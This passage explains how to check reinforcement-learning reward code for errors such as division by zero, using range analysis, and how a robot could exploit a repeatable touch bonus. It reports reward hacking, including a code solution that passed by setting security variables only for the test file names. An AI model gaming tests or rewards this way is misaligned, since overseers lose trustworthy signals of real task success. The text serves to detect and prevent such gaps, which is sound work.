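If distance_to_goal is 0, this division fails or makes the reward
infinite. This can happen when an episode starts at the goal.

Try:  reward(distance_to_goal=0.0, speed=1.0, target_speed=1.0, touched=False)
Fix:  closeness = 1 / (distance_to_goal + 0.1)
```

The rule ignores `target_speed`. That avoids the false alarm, but the rule would miss a real error if the settings ever allowed a target speed of zero.

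For the range analysis, suppose the author has declared that the distance lies between 0 and 2 and the speed between 0 and 3. The report would look like this:

```text
reward.py, line 2:  1 / distance_to_goal
  Possible division by zero.
  distance_to_goal: 0 to 2 (declared)

reward.py, line 3:  speed / target_speed
  Possible division by zero.
  target_speed: any number (no range declared)
  Can it be 0? If not, declare its range.
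```

The researcher looks up the settings and declares that `target_speed` lies between 0.5 and 2.0. This range excludes zero, so the second alarm disappears. After she repairs the first term by adding 0.1 to the distance, the analysis can bound every term. Closeness lies between about 0.48 and 10, pace between 0 and 6, and the bonus between 0 and 1, so the reward for a single step is at most 17.

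Such bounds can also expose a bad repair. If she had added 0.000001 instead of 0.1, the division would be safe but the reward could reach a million. The pattern check would accept this repair, but the range analysis would raise an alarm if she had set a limit on the reward, such as 100.

**A wrong declaration** invalidates the proof without warning. Suppose a colleague lowers the minimum target speed to 0 so that the robot also learns to stand still, but nobody updates the declaration. The range analysis still raises no alarm, and the division fails during training. If he lowers the minimum to 0.001 instead, nothing fails, but the pace term can reach 3,000 instead of 6. The group can prevent this by generating the declaration from the settings file, or by having the simulator compare `target_speed` with its declared range at the start of each episode.

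She could instead write the limit into the reward, as `speed / max(target_speed, 0.5)`. The analysis can then determine from the code alone that the divisor is never zero. Developers often fix numerical errors this way. Of the 13 such fixes Li and colleagues examined in neural network code, 12 restricted a value to a range. However, a target speed of 0 would then count as 0.5, so the robot would earn points for moving when it should stand still.

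### Why both designs miss the touch bonus

Neither design reports the touch bonus, because its value stays within range and its code looks like that of a harmless bonus. The check in *CUA-Gym* that compares the starting state with the finished one would also miss it, because the problem is how often the robot collects the bonus between those two states.

The checker needs a statement of intent, such as "delivering the object must earn more than touching it repeatedly." A program can test this on two recorded or simulated episodes. Suppose the object starts 1.9 meters from the goal, the author has repaired the first term by adding 0.1, and the pace term is left out. A robot that touches the object every second step for 1,000 steps earns 500 points for closeness and 500 for touches. If the episode ends on delivery, a robot that carries the object steadily to the goal in 100 steps earns only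 about 160 points, so the reward fails the test.

Removing the bonus would not be enough, because a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps would earn 500 points for closeness. If the episode continued after delivery, the successful robot would earn 10 points per step at the goal and finish with about 9,200. The same reward code would then pass the check, although an agent might still learn only to touch the object if it discovered that first. The author therefore has to specify when an episode ends as well as which behavior is better.

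Other reward languages could make such statements easier to write or test. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) uses a language for monitoring programs while they run. A language that tracks earlier events could let a reward's author give a bonus only once per episode. *Highly Incremental* (2026) adds a reward statement to programs that involve chance and gives rules for calculating the expected total reward. A tool could use these rules to compare the expected rewards for touching and delivering without recording any episodes, but someone would first have to describe the simulator in that language.

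Graders also need statements of intent. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) notes that "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a mathematics problem but different answers when the task is to read text from an image. It recommends unit tests for the reward code in each domain. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* describes a solution that passed even though it set certain security variables only for the exact file names used in the tests. Neither a range analysis nor a simple pattern check of the grader would have revealed the gap.

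Additional tests can close such gaps, but they can also be wrong. When a language model wrote tests to block known exploits, 61.9 percent of the tests failed on the correct reference solution. First running each new test on that solution exposes this kind of mistake.
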